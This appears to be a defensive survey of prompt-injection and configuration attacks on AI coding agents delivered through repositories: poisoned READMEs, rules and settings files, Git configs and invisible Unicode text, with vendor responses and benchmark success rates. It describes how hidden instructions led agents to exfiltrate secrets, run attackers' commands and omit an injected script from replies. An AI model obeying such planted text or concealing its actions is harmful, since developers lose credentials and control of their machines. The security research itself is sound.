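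In November 2026, Worty and Madder (2026) published another disclosure about Codex, *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*. They began with a prompt injection in the workflow that labels Codex's issues, escaped from the sandbox, and used a tampered cache to work towards the npm package that OpenAI's users install. The Cline attack had used the same cache step, and Cline had removed the cache from its release workflows nine months earlier.

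## A README in a cloned repository: Gemini CLI

A README can reach the people who use the software directly, whereas the attacks on Cline and Codex reached them through the maintainers' build servers. Developers often clone an unfamiliar project, copying the whole repository to their computer, and ask an agent to explain it. The agent then reads the README. Some settings files can take effect as soon as someone opens the folder, but a README does nothing until the agent reads it.

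Google released Gemini CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, on June 25, 2025. Two days later the security company Tracebit reported to Google that a README could make the agent run an attacker's commands on the user's computer without the user noticing.

### An injection inside a software licence

Tracebit built a repository containing a harmless Python script, which gave people something to ask about, and a README. The README held the full text of the GNU General Public License, a long and common software licence, with the injection placed inside it. The injection was visible to anyone who scrolled far enough, but experienced developers recognise the licence from its first few words and stop reading, while the model receives the full text.

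Gemini CLI asked the user before running a shell command, so persuading the model was not enough. But the user could tell it to stop asking about a particular command for the rest of the session. The agent first asked to run a harmless text search, which any agent might use to look for setup instructions. If the user approved this for the whole session, the agent then ran a harmful command without asking again, because Gemini CLI's check that a command matched the approved one was too superficial. A separate flaw in how the program displayed commands kept the harmful part off the screen.

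In the demonstration, the harmful command sent the user's environment variables to an outside server after the user had typed only two things. Environment variables are settings that programs read from the user's session, and they often include passwords and access tokens. The same weakness would have let an attacker delete files or take control of the machine.

Tracebit blames a combination of prompt injection, poor validation and a misleading display. The last two were ordinary programming errors that Google could fix. The GitHub MCP server had no such errors, so Invariant Labs said a patch could not solve the problem there.

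### What the user did

The attack needed four actions from the user, in this order:

1. Clone the repository.
2. Start Gemini CLI in the project's folder, with its default settings.
3. Ask about the code. In the video that CyberScoop's *Researchers flag flaw in Google's AI coding assistant* describes, the researcher simply asks the agent to have a look at the codebase.
4. Approve the text search, and let the agent repeat it for the rest of the session.

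A careful person would have had little reason to refuse the first three steps. People often explore strangers' code, to review an open-source library or a job candidate's work, and asking for a description seems safer than running the program. A cautious user could have limited what the harmful command could reach by turning on a sandbox at the second step. But the attack didn't require the user to say they trusted the code or to turn on a mode that skips approvals.

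Approving the search once was also sensible, since the search was harmless. The only step a careful person might have refused was approving it for the whole session. Even that seemed minor because, as Tracebit points out, anyone who knows the search tool expects to need more than one attempt.

This differs from choosing "Always Allow" in the GitHub MCP case, where the owner had approved every later call to the tool. Gemini CLI's user had approved more searches, and the program wrongly applied that approval to something else. The approval also expired when the session ended, so the attacker had to obtain it again in each new session, but Tracebit found that it could do this reliably.

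### Google's rating and the fix

Google first rated the report priority 2, severity 4. On July 23 it raised the rating to priority 1, severity 1, and passed the problem to the product team. Google released the fix in version 0.1.14 on July 25, and Tracebit published its findings on July 28, the date it had agreed on with Google.

Google uses these ratings to organise its own work, and they are not CVSS scores. Its issue tracker guide describes a priority 1 issue as one that "needs to be addressed quickly", one level below emergencies that need immediate work, and notes that teams generally use different criteria. The report had spent 26 days at the lower rating, and Google released the fix two days after raising it. In the month between Gemini CLI's release and the fix, several other people independently found at least the weakness in how it recognised approved commands, so an attacker could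 plausibly have found it too.

In the fixed version, the same injection produces a prompt that shows the harmful command and asks the user to approve the extra programs the command needs. CyberScoop reports that the user can now see that the agent would run a tool for transferring data. The model may still follow the README, so the user has to read the prompt and refuse.

Google told Tracebit that its security model centres on sandboxing, and that anyone who chooses to work without a sandbox sees a permanent red warning. Tracebit confirms that the warning was on screen throughout its demonstration. But Gemini CLI ran without a sandbox by default, so most users working without one probably hadn't chosen to.

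Tracebit also investigated OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude and found neither vulnerable. Both checked commands more rigorously than Gemini CLI, and their models seemed more resistant to the injection. According to security advisory GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g, Gemini CLI's list of allowed commands later failed again in a mode that approves tool calls automatically, and version 0.39.1 fixed the problem.

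### A harmful step inside a routine repair: Claude Code

In Tracebit's demonstration, the agent did something its user had not asked for. A year later, researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems, showed that an attack could succeed even when the agent did exactly what it was told. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a developer who asks Claude Code to get a newly cloned project running.

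The project's notes described an ordinary first-time setup. Claude Code installed the project's dependencies and tried to start the project, which stopped with an error message containing a command to initialise it. The agent therefore ran the command, which started a setup script that fetched a value from outside the repository and executed it as a command. This gave the attacker a remote shell on the developer's machine, with the developer's rights. The developer saw only routine setup messages.

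Hall and Engelbrecht emphasise that the repository contained no malicious code. The harmful command arrived only when the script ran, so nobody could find it by scanning the repository, and the attacker could replace it without changing a file there. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* likewise describes Claude Code as following "legitimate installation steps". Both descriptions slightly understate the danger visible in the repository, because it contained a script that would execute whatever an outsider supplied. A careful reviewer who read that script should have refused to run it.

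The developer's request was riskier than the one in the Gemini CLI case, because asking to get a project running means agreeing to run it, while asking for an explanation does not. A developer who followed the same notes by hand would have run the same script. A careful person therefore had more reason to hesitate before making the request, but there was no suspicious command to refuse afterwards. Training a model to ignore instructions that conflict with the user's request would not have helped much, because these instructions helped carry out the request.

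Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show what a setup command will run, including any scripts it starts and anything those scripts fetch. They advise developers to treat setup instructions in unfamiliar repositories as untrusted code, whatever the agent recommends. They do not say how often the attack worked.

Asking an agent to check a project before using it can also be dangerous. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports that a request for a security review of a library was enough to make Claude Code and Codex run a malicious program, with no approval or trust prompt. Both agents were in modes where a classifier approves most commands for the user. In some runs the model detected something odd about the planted files but ran the program anyway. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* names the researchers as Heidy Khlaaf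 and Boyan Milanov, who published on July 8, 2026. They informed both vendors, although the attack fell outside the vendors' disclosure policies.

The AI Now Institute recommends not giving untrusted material to any agent that can execute code. That would prevent these attacks, but it would also rule out much of what people use coding agents for.

The brief also mentions a real case in which the maintainer of jqwik, a testing library for Java, targeted the project's users by adding instructions for AI agents to delete tests and code. Claude Code detected and stopped this attempt, but other agents did not. Hidden attacks in popular READMEs were very rare in Nakibly and Babo's census.

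### How much the request matters

*Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures how a user's request affects the outcome when the attack stays the same. Its benchmark, CIPR ("Coding In Poisoned Repos"), was published in August and uses 20 real open-source projects, five each in Python, JavaScript, C and Java. The projects contain planted code that would send a file from the machine to a mock attacker's server.

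The agent was Codex with the model GPT-5.4, and it could act without asking for approval. In each run it received one of four tasks: set up the project, run its tests, fix a reported bug or add a requested feature. The researchers also used four styles of wording, three sets of standing instructions and two ways of placing the code. Trying every combination in all 20 projects took 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 20 = 1,920 runs.

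An attack counted as successful if the mock server received the file. A second model read the record of each run and judged whether the agent had warned the user. Human annotators checked 192 of these records and found the same overall warning rate.

| Request | Location of the planted code | Attack succeeded | Agent warned the user | Task completed and attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Test file | 45.5% | 9.4% | 34.9% |
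| Set up the project | Configuration file | 24.9% | 34.9% | 50.0% |
| Add a feature | Test file | 14.8% | 1.5% | 36.7% |
| Fix a bug | Test file | 8.6% | 1.3% | 44.7% |

A poisoned test file was more than five times as likely to cause a leak when the user asked the agent to run the tests as when the user asked it to fix a bug. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 41.1 to 50.0 percent for test runs and 6.4 to 11.5 percent for bug fixes, so sampling error can't explain the gap. Zhu and colleagues think the agent ran the poisoned files less often during bug fixes. It almost never gave a warning during them, so greater alertness doesn't explain the lower leak rate.

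Setting up a project produced far more warnings than running its tests. In the runs without extra standing instructions, the agent read the planted file in 72.3 percent of test runs and 86.4 percent of setup runs. When it had read the file, the attack still succeeded more often in test runs (51.3 percent) than in setup runs (26.4 percent), so unopened files don't fully explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the agent inspects configuration files during setup but treats test files as something to execute. This is plausible, but the file changed along with the task, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the request.

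The wording of the request mattered less. Very terse requests lowered the attack's success rate from 25.8 to 20.5 percent. The paper gives two explanations that are hard to reconcile: the agent explored more and so discovered the poisoned files, and it did less work and never reached them. The second fits the results better, because the agent gave no more warnings than usual and completed fewer tasks. In one matched pair of runs, it made 37 tool calls with the terse request and 52 with the ordinary one. Requests full of typing errors had no statistically significant effect on the attack's success rate.

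In a third of the runs, the standing instructions included security rules, such as a ban on executing unverified code. These rules raised the warning rate to 14.8 percent, from 10.1 percent with ordinary instructions and 10.5 percent with none. But the attack still succeeded in 22.3 percent of runs with security rules, compared with 25.5 percent with ordinary instructions and 22.6 percent with none. Those differences in success rate are small enough to be chance. Often the agent issued its warning only after the planted code had run, too late to prevent the theft of a password but still in time for the developer to replace it.

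The choice of agent made a larger difference. Without extra instructions, the attack succeeded in 22.6 percent of runs on Codex with GPT-5.4, but in only 7.7 percent when the same model ran in OpenCode, another coding agent. It succeeded in 6.6 percent of runs on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Running the tests was the riskiest request in every combination of agent and model, though only by a small margin in OpenCode.

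CIPR planted code in test and configuration files, not text in a README. A poisoned test file executes when the tests run, whether or not the model follows any instruction in it, and it would do the same for a developer who ran the tests by hand. The percentages therefore show how often an agent ran code that it should have examined first. They don't give the odds that an attack like Tracebit's would succeed, because that attack depends on the model following instructions in a README. They also don't show how often a person would have stopped the attack at an approval prompt, because there were no prompts. CIPR is closer to the 0DIN demonstration, where the harm also came from running the project's own code.

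### Instructions in real READMEs

In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted instructions for leaking a private file into 500 real READMEs and gave samples of these to a commercial agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025. The agent sent private data off the machine in up to 85 percent of runs. The project's programming language and the position of the text in the README made little difference. The agent was much more cautious about emailing a private file than about uploading or copying it, although all three would have leaked the same data.

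The 85 percent figure is weak evidence about current models, since an ordinary injection rarely worked on most of the models Ye and colleagues tested. Kao and colleagues tried four other models in a simulation where no real data could leave. These attempted the leak in 46 to 79 percent of runs, but they were also older models.

Their test of another agent, OpenDevin, gives some support to Google's case for sandboxing. OpenDevin found the private file and tried to send it, but failed because its sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. The AI Now Institute cautions that sandboxes have had vulnerabilities too, including two in Claude Code's sandbox.

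Kao and colleagues also suggest restricting agents to one level of links from a README, so that they cannot follow a chain of linked documents. Their results give this limited support. Attacks became less successful beyond two links, but they worked better one link away than in the README itself.

Reading the README first may not protect the user either. Kao and colleagues asked 15 people at a European university, who had all used READMEs before, to review three files each and point out anything that needed clarifying, revising or removing. None of them identified the injected instructions as suspicious. The researchers deliberately avoided mentioning security, and people looking for an attack might have done better. But developers skimming a new project's README usually aren't looking for one.

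## Rules and settings files that load when a repository is opened: Claude Code

Unlike a README, some files in a repository take effect as soon as somebody starts the agent in the project's folder.

A rules file, commonly named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, holds a project's standing instructions, such as which libraries to use and how to name files. The agent adds this text to what the model reads. An attacker can write instructions in a rules file, but the model may not follow them if they look odd.

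The agent's program applies a settings file directly, without going through the model. Claude Code reads .claude/settings.json, along with .mcp.json, which lists MCP servers to start. Settings can include "hooks", commands that the program runs at fixed points in a session, for example to tidy the code after every edit. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), a report from the security company Check Point, explains that hooks guarantee a step happens whatever the model does, a guarantee that is just as useful to an attacker.

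Projects keep these files in the repository so that everyone who clones it gets the same configuration. But anyone who can get a change accepted can alter them, and Donenfeld and Vanunu warn that reviewers rarely examine them as closely as code.

### Why people group settings files with prompt injection

Discussions of prompt injection often include malicious settings files, although these files don't deceive a model. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a Claude Code flaw, CVE-2025-65099, as its first example. The paper attributes such attacks to the assistant's inability to reliably separate instructions from data.

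GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes a flaw in how Claude Code checked the version of Yarn, a program that installs JavaScript packages. Yarn's configuration files in the project could run code during that check, without any involvement from the model.

The grouping is still understandable, because in both attacks a stranger's file gets into a repository, a developer starts an agent there, and the stranger's command runs with the developer's permissions. The two can also combine, since an agent following injected instructions may rewrite its own settings, as GitHub Copilot did.

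Rules files and settings files need different defences. Training a model to resist injection does not protect against a malicious settings file. A vendor can fix a flaw in how the program handles settings by changing when it reads the file or which settings it accepts from a repository. Rules files are harder to secure because the model is supposed to follow them.

### How often a rules file persuades the model

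*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested poisoned rules files on GitHub Copilot in VS Code and on Cursor, a code editor built around an AI agent. The attacks succeeded up to 84 percent of the time.

The researchers took five rules files from a popular public collection and paired each with a real open-source project. They added one harmful instruction per test. The 314 instructions covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods, and ranged from listing files to stealing passwords. In each test, the user asked the agent to reorganise the code according to the rules file. Both editors ran commands without asking for approval.

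When Cursor chose the model automatically, the attacks succeeded in 66.9 to 84.1 percent of tests, depending on the project. The researchers compared editors and models on one of the five projects:

| Editor | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% or 73.9% (the paper gives both) |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
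| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more vulnerable in Cursor than in Copilot, so the software around the model made a large difference, as it did in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

An attack counted as a success if the agent ran a command that matched the harmful one, even in part. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that the agent had carried out the whole action in 89.6 percent of the successes.

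The exact wording of the user's request had little effect on whether attacks succeeded. In a smaller test with 20 of the instructions, 15 attacks succeeded with the standard request and 18 or 19 with each of four alternatives, including one that did not mention the rules file. The request mattered far more in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark of poisoned code, but an agent is likely to consult a rules file whatever the task.

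The wording of the injection mattered much more. With two plainer versions, the number of successes fell to 0 and 1 out of 20. The 84 percent figure therefore applies to an effective wording on an editor with no approval prompts.

Approval prompts would not have been a complete defence either. In another test, the injected instruction was for the agent to put the harmful command in the project's source code. The resulting code contained signs of the attack in 277 of 314 cases. A developer who later ran the program normally would also have run the attacker's command.

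The study used models from early 2025, and Liu and colleagues' 2026 article repeats its figures without testing newer models. Other research suggests that newer models resist injected instructions better, but unevenly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 2.51 percent of attempts in coding scenarios succeeded. These attempts include every conversation a competitor started, even those that never led to a submission, so the figure probably understates what a persistent attacker could achieve.

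*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injections in files and tool outputs, found that 19.6 percent of attacked runs ended in a compromise. The rate was 26.3 percent for GPT-5, 12.6 percent for the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4 percent for the small GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often treated the injected instruction as something it had to do before the user's task. It finished the user's task in 94.3 percent of attacked runs, so the user would usually have had little reason to look for anything else.

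*Bad Memory* (2026) tested one attack through CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md and two through other files that store lasting instructions and preferences. In tests that paired different attacks across sessions, GPT-5.2 followed the injection in 23.3 percent of trials on average. Each pairing had only ten trials, and the rates for individual pairings ranged from 0 to 50 percent.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised one planted rule, which told it to always recommend a particular credit card. It detected that the rule was in the wrong file and contradicted another rule about staying neutral between brands. A rule that fitted in better would be harder for a model to detect, and an attacker can hide a rule from human reviewers by writing it in invisible characters.

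### Before and after Claude Code's trust prompt

Between July and October 2025, Donenfeld and Vanunu's team reported three flaws that involved settings files and Claude Code's trust prompt.

In the first case, the researchers put a hook in .claude/settings.json, started Claude Code and accepted a prompt that mentioned executing files "with your permission". Because of that wording, and because Claude Code normally asked before running a shell command, they expected a second prompt. The hook ran as soon as they accepted the first one.

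Anthropic responded with a clearer warning. It conceded in its advisory that the old prompt "did not properly document" what accepting it would allow (reproduced in Vulners' *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning*).

The second flaw, CVE-2025-59536, didn't require the user to accept anything. Users now saw a new warning that commands in .mcp.json might run, which would have put off some victims, so the researchers looked for a way around it. They found that a repository could use .claude/settings.json to approve the MCP servers listed in its own .mcp.json. Claude Code then started the server before the user could read the trust prompt. In the demonstration, a calculator opened on top of the unanswered prompt.

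Anthropic's advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), confirms that the victim only had to start Claude Code in the folder. Anthropic's fix made servers wait for the user's approval. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) lists versions before 1.0.111 as affected.

The third flaw, CVE-2026-21852, could leak the user's API key without running any code. A repository's .claude/settings.json could change the address to which Claude Code sent its model requests, so an attacker could direct them to their own server. Claude Code included the API key in every request and began sending requests before the user answered the trust prompt.

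With the key, the attacker could run up charges on the victim's account. The researchers found that the attacker could also read or delete files that colleagues had stored in a shared Anthropic workspace.

Accounts of the fix differ. Donenfeld and Vanunu write that Claude Code now sends no requests until the user accepts the trust prompt. Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report from another security company, describes a stronger fix that stops a repository from changing the address at all. If the fix only delays requests, the key could still leak after a user accepts the prompt in a malicious folder.

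Other researchers found more ways around the trust prompt. Nizry, in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, reports that hooks and a setting for a script that supplies the API key could both run code before the user answered it. Anthropic had fixed both by version 2.0.71, in December 2025. OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026) describes a later flaw, CVE-2026-33068, that could let the user enter a more permissive mode without seeing the prompt.

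In all of these except the first hook flaw, Claude Code acted before the user had answered, and the repository could influence what it did.

### The same problem in OpenAI Codex CLI

*CVE-2025-61260* (Mill and Vanunu, 2025) describes a similar flaw in Codex CLI, the terminal version of OpenAI's coding agent. A repository could include a file of environment variables that made Codex look for its configuration inside the project. If that configuration listed an MCP server, Codex started the server immediately, without asking the user to approve it or checking whether its entry had changed since an earlier run.

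An attacker could therefore add a harmless server, then replace its command after the project's reviewers had accepted the server. The victim only had to clone or update the project and start Codex.

OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.23.0 by preventing the project's file from redirecting Codex in this way. Mill and Vanunu tested the fix and confirmed that it worked. *OpenAI Codex CLI* (2025), an entry in Mend.io's vulnerability database, also lists only earlier versions as affected. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-61260* lists 0.23.0 as vulnerable too, which is probably a mistake.

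Check Point's four findings compare as follows:

| Flaw | Files that acted | When they acted | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code hooks | .claude/settings.json | After the user accepted the trust prompt | July 21, 2025 | August 26, 2025 |
| CVE-2025-59536 (Claude Code) | .mcp.json and .claude/settings.json | Before the user answered | September 3, 2025 | September 22, 2025 |
| CVE-2026-21852 (Claude Code) | .claude/settings.json | Before the user answered | October 28, 2025 | December 28, 2025 |
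| CVE-2025-61260 (Codex CLI) | .env and .codex/config.toml | At startup, with no prompt | August 7, 2025 | August 20, 2025 |

### Git settings that arrive in an archive

An ordinary clone can include all the files in that table. It doesn't copy the settings that Git, the program that records a project's history, keeps in the .git folder.

On September 1, 2026, Manifold Security disclosed that a repository's Git settings could run code through seven command-line agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, goose, Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws, four of them still unfixed that day.

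One Git setting, meant to speed up work on large projects, contains a command that Git runs to find out which files have changed. The command runs whenever another program checks the project's status. Agents do this in the background to learn which version of the code they are working on and what has changed. If a stranger wrote the setting, the stranger's command runs with the user's permissions.

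The agent's program calls Git directly, so the command runs outside the sandbox and no approval prompt appears. Manifold stressed that the problem was not in the model.

The moment of attack varied between products:

| Agent | When the code ran | Status on September 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | One flaw fixed, another open |
| Hermes Agent | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | Open |
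| Qwen Code | Before the user logged in | Open |
| Grok Build | At the user's first keystroke | Open |
| goose | When the user started a code review, before any contact with the model | Fixed |

Cursor and OpenAI had also released fixes.

This attack depends on the hostile repository's local Git settings, which cloning and fetching don't copy. The folder therefore has to arrive with its .git folder intact, as it might in a zip archive, on a shared drive or on a USB stick. In *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*, paddo (2026) notes that all of Manifold's demonstrations used a zip file, and that people do give agents a client's archive or a colleague's folder to work on.

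This attack is harder to spread than a poisoned settings file in a public project, because the attacker has to get an archive to the victim, who then has to unpack it and start an agent inside. But in Claude Code and Hermes Agent, the attack would have taken effect before the victim could refuse the trust prompt.

A separate Cursor flaw required only an ordinary clone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that the repository could run commands before the trust prompt and outside the sandbox, even if the user had turned the sandbox on. Manifold reported the flaw on July 20, 2026, and three days later Cursor stopped commands from running before the trust prompt. Cursor then closed the report as "informative", meaning it had no security impact, and published no advisory.

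VS Code's developers had fixed the problem with Git settings in 2021 by running no Git operations until the user trusted the folder. Nizry's team at the security company Sonar later found the same problem in Claude Code. In November 2025 Anthropic stopped Claude Code from checking the project's status before the trust prompt. The program still ran other Git commands, though, and Nizry found another Git setting that made one of them run an attacker's code. Anthropic fixed that in December. By June 2026, according to Manifold, Claude Code was again checking the status before the prompt.

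paddo thinks the problem returned because Anthropic removes dangerous settings each time Claude Code calls Git, instead of delaying every call until the user has accepted. Any new feature that calls Git then needs the same protection. The flaw still open on September 1 was in a cloud code-review feature that Anthropic had added after the earlier repairs, which fits this explanation. paddo tested a slightly newer version of Claude Code in its non-interactive mode and found the original route closed.

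Vendors also differed in what they told users. OpenAI published three CVEs, each for a different Git setting, and goose's maintainers published one. paddo found no advisory from Cursor and no mention of the fixes in the Claude Code release notes. xAI had closed an earlier report about Grok Build as "informative", the same label Cursor had used.

### What does accepting a trust prompt mean?

Anthropic has repeatedly treated code that runs before the trust prompt as a vulnerability. There is more disagreement about what may run after the user accepts the prompt. Adversa AI showed that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI all start a repository's own MCP servers at that point, and that a repository can be set up so that this needs no separate approval.

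Anthropic declined Adversa AI's report. According to Adversa AI, Anthropic considers a user who accepts the prompt to have consented to the project's whole configuration, including any MCP servers that start afterwards.

This position has practical advantages. Building or testing a project runs its code anyway, so a developer who plans to work on it will soon give its authors much the same power. A single question also sets a clear boundary, so code that runs before the user answers is easy to recognise as a flaw. Teams want shared settings to work without further questions, which would add to confirmation fatigue.

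A more detailed prompt would also struggle to list everything a project might do. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) shows that a project's settings could make Claude Code run a program from the repository in place of the real Git. This required no hook or MCP server, so a prompt listing only those would have missed it. Datadog advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script, which is close to Anthropic's view.

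The researchers argue that people can't consent to something they don't know about. Since version 2.1, Claude Code's prompt has asked whether the user created or trusts the project, and has explained that Claude Code can read, edit and execute files "here". It doesn't mention MCP servers, which can read the user's passwords and other projects elsewhere on the machine, and can start before the model has done anything. A developer may reasonably think that accepting only lets the agent work on the project's code.

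Anthropic's own record supports this argument. In 2025 it accepted that an inadequate warning was itself a vulnerability and introduced a clearer warning. According to Adversa AI, the prompt before version 2.1 mentioned that .mcp.json could run code and gave users the option to trust the folder with MCP servers turned off, but the current prompt does neither.

Adversa AI also points out that if a repository tries to turn off Claude Code's approval prompts, the user sees a red warning with "No, exit" selected by default. A repository that approves its own MCP server triggers no such warning, although the server can do at least as much damage. Anthropic replied that the two settings concern different parts of the product and that the warning is an additional layer of protection for one of them.

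Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI can keep trusting a folder after its configuration changes, so someone who trusted a harmless project months ago may run whatever a later contributor adds. Mindgard recommends tying trust to the contents of the configuration and asking the user again when they change.

According to Datadog Security Labs, Codex already does this for hooks. It asks the user to review each hook and asks again if the hook's definition changes. But the review doesn't cover changes to a script the hook runs, and a project's MCP servers need no second review.

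Attackers have already exploited trust prompts. Datadog Security Labs cites the "Contagious Interview" campaign, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust malicious projects, and VS Code then ran tasks from those projects. Developers who think they are being interviewed for a job have a strong reason to accept the trust prompt. In another case, three malicious npm packages installed Claude Code hooks that ran each time a developer reopened an affected project.

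Anthropic's argument is weakest for unattended agents. Claude Code shows no trust prompt on a build server, and Adversa AI found that Claude Code Action enables a project's MCP servers automatically. If a workflow runs the action on code from a stranger's pull request, an MCP server configured in that code can start without anyone's approval.

A better trust prompt would help a developer at a computer. Gemini CLI lists the project's MCP servers by name and Cursor CLI at least mentions them, so Anthropic could plausibly do the same. All four agents preselect the answer that trusts the folder, and changing that default would make careless acceptance less likely. But an attacker can give a malicious server an ordinary name, and a developer who has just received a project may have no way to judge whether the server is safe.

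Datadog Security Labs recommends opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment that holds no valuable credentials. Adversa AI recommends that Claude Code users also block project MCP servers in a protected settings file that is outside the repository and can't be overridden by the repository's files.

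## Instructions a human reader cannot see: the Rules File Backdoor

A project's rules file can contain instructions that never appear on the screen, so reading the file before starting an agent there may not protect a developer. The security company Pillar Security showed this in March 2025. Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, calls the attack the "Rules File Backdoor".

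### A web page with an extra script

Karliner's team wrote a rules file for Cursor that looked like ordinary advice on HTML but also contained instructions in invisible Unicode characters. When a user asked Cursor's agent for a simple web page, the agent added a script from an attacker-controlled website. The script would run in the browser of anyone who opened the page.

The hidden text included an instruction not to mention the script, and the agent left it out of its reply. According to SC Media, the text also described the script as a security measure that company policy required. The researchers got the same result with GitHub Copilot.

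A routine request from the user was enough to trigger the attack, but someone first had to add the file to the project. Developers copy rules files from forums, public collections and starter templates, and a stranger can propose one in a pull request. Karliner found that GitHub didn't display the hidden characters during pull request review either, so a maintainer could read every visible line of a poisoned file and approve it. From then on, the file affected every team member who asked the agent to write code, and it often remained in copies of the project.

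The script was visible in the finished page, so a developer who read the generated code could have found it. Karliner therefore goes too far in writing that invisible characters defeat any protection that depends on a human in the loop. Karliner recommends checking generated code for unexpected links to outside resources, though one extra line is easy to miss in a large change. Karliner doesn't report how often the attack worked.

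### How a character can be in a file but not on the screen

A text file stores a sequence of numbers, and the Unicode standard defines which character each number stands for. To display the text, a program looks up each character's shape in a font. Some characters have no shape of their own because they are meant to affect the text around them, for example by controlling whether neighbouring letters join, which way a line runs, or whether a symbol appears as an emoji.

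The Unicode Consortium's *Display of Unsupported Characters* specifies that a program that doesn't support these characters should make them invisible and give them no width. Some programs have a mode that reveals them, but most readers have no reason to turn it on.

The model receives tokens made from the stored characters, including those the user can't see on screen. Some invisible characters, such as the "tag characters", can spell out a whole message. According to *Chapter 23* of the Unicode Consortium's Unicode Standard, tag characters were meant for labelling text internally. The standard now discourages using them to mark a text's language.

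HTML comments are easier to find than invisible Unicode characters, because anyone who opens the raw text can read them. Invisible Unicode characters don't appear in the raw text unless the editor reveals them.

A model that receives invisible characters may not understand them as instructions. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models trivia questions with a hidden instruction to give a different answer. Without any hint that the text was there, the models followed it in at most 1.1 percent of cases, and in 0 to 11 percent when they could run Python code, which would let them decode the characters.

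The rates rose sharply when Graves used the system prompt to tell the models about the hidden characters. With these hints and the ability to run code, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction written in tag characters. GPT-5.2 followed almost none of those, but it followed about 70 percent of the instructions in a different invisible encoding. An attacker who controls only a document normally can't add hints to the system prompt, so the high rates are better evidence that models can decode hidden text than that they will do so unprompted. The rates are also hard to compare with Pillar's result, because an agent is supposed to obey a rules file but not a trivia question.

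Vendors can also change how an agent reacts. In February 2026, Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* described hidden instructions in a skill, a file that teaches an agent how to do a type of task. With automatic approval for the shell turned on, Claude Code followed the instructions and ran a shell command. When the researcher tried again on February 10, Claude Code consistently detected the hidden characters and refused. It wasn't clear whether Anthropic had intended this as a lasting defence.

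### Cursor's and GitHub's responses

Pillar reported the problem to Cursor on February 26, 2025. Cursor replied on March 6 that the risk was the users' responsibility, and it held to that position on March 8, after Pillar had sent a fuller demonstration. GitHub received the report on March 12 and replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions.

This answer is somewhat convincing for the script, since the user could see it in the generated code. It is much less convincing for the rules file, because people can't review text they can't see. GitHub has since made much the same point in the design rules for its own agents. It warns that a stranger could hide instructions in an issue, and that a maintainer who assigned the issue to Copilot would not know about them.

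On May 1, 2025, GitHub (2025) introduced a warning on its website for files that contain hidden Unicode text, and referred readers to Pillar's research. The warning advises them to open the file in an editor that reveals the characters, as VS Code does by default, and to check that they are necessary. GitHub already had a narrower warning, described in *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021), for characters that change the direction of text, which can make code look different from what the computer runs.

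The new warning helps reviewers notice the hidden characters, but it appears only on GitHub's website, so a developer who clones the project without viewing the file there won't see it. The characters also remain in the file, so the agent still receives them.

GitHub goes further in some of its own products by removing the text. In December 2025, it added a filter to its MCP server that strips invisible characters, unsafe HTML and undisplayed parts of code blocks from issues and pull requests. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot's cloud agent never receives certain hidden text, such as HTML comments in issues. But Guan used an HTML comment against GitHub's Copilot agent in the attack published in April 2026, so Copilot's filter was either added after the attack or missed that comment. In its design rules, GitHub promises only to "attempt to remove" hidden text.

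### Why hiding is not a carrier

Pillar's instructions reached the model through the rules file, and would have reached it even if they had been visible. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Custom Instructions and Risks* shows that a single line in Copilot's instructions file can make Copilot add a backdoor to a program, an attack that doesn't require invisible characters.

The same hiding methods appear in very different carriers. The attack on Azure DevOps used an HTML comment in a pull request, and SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* describes hidden comments that steered GitHub's chat assistant. Hiding the text doesn't change who can write to the carrier or what the victim must do. Pillar's user would have asked for the same web page whether or not the instructions were hidden.

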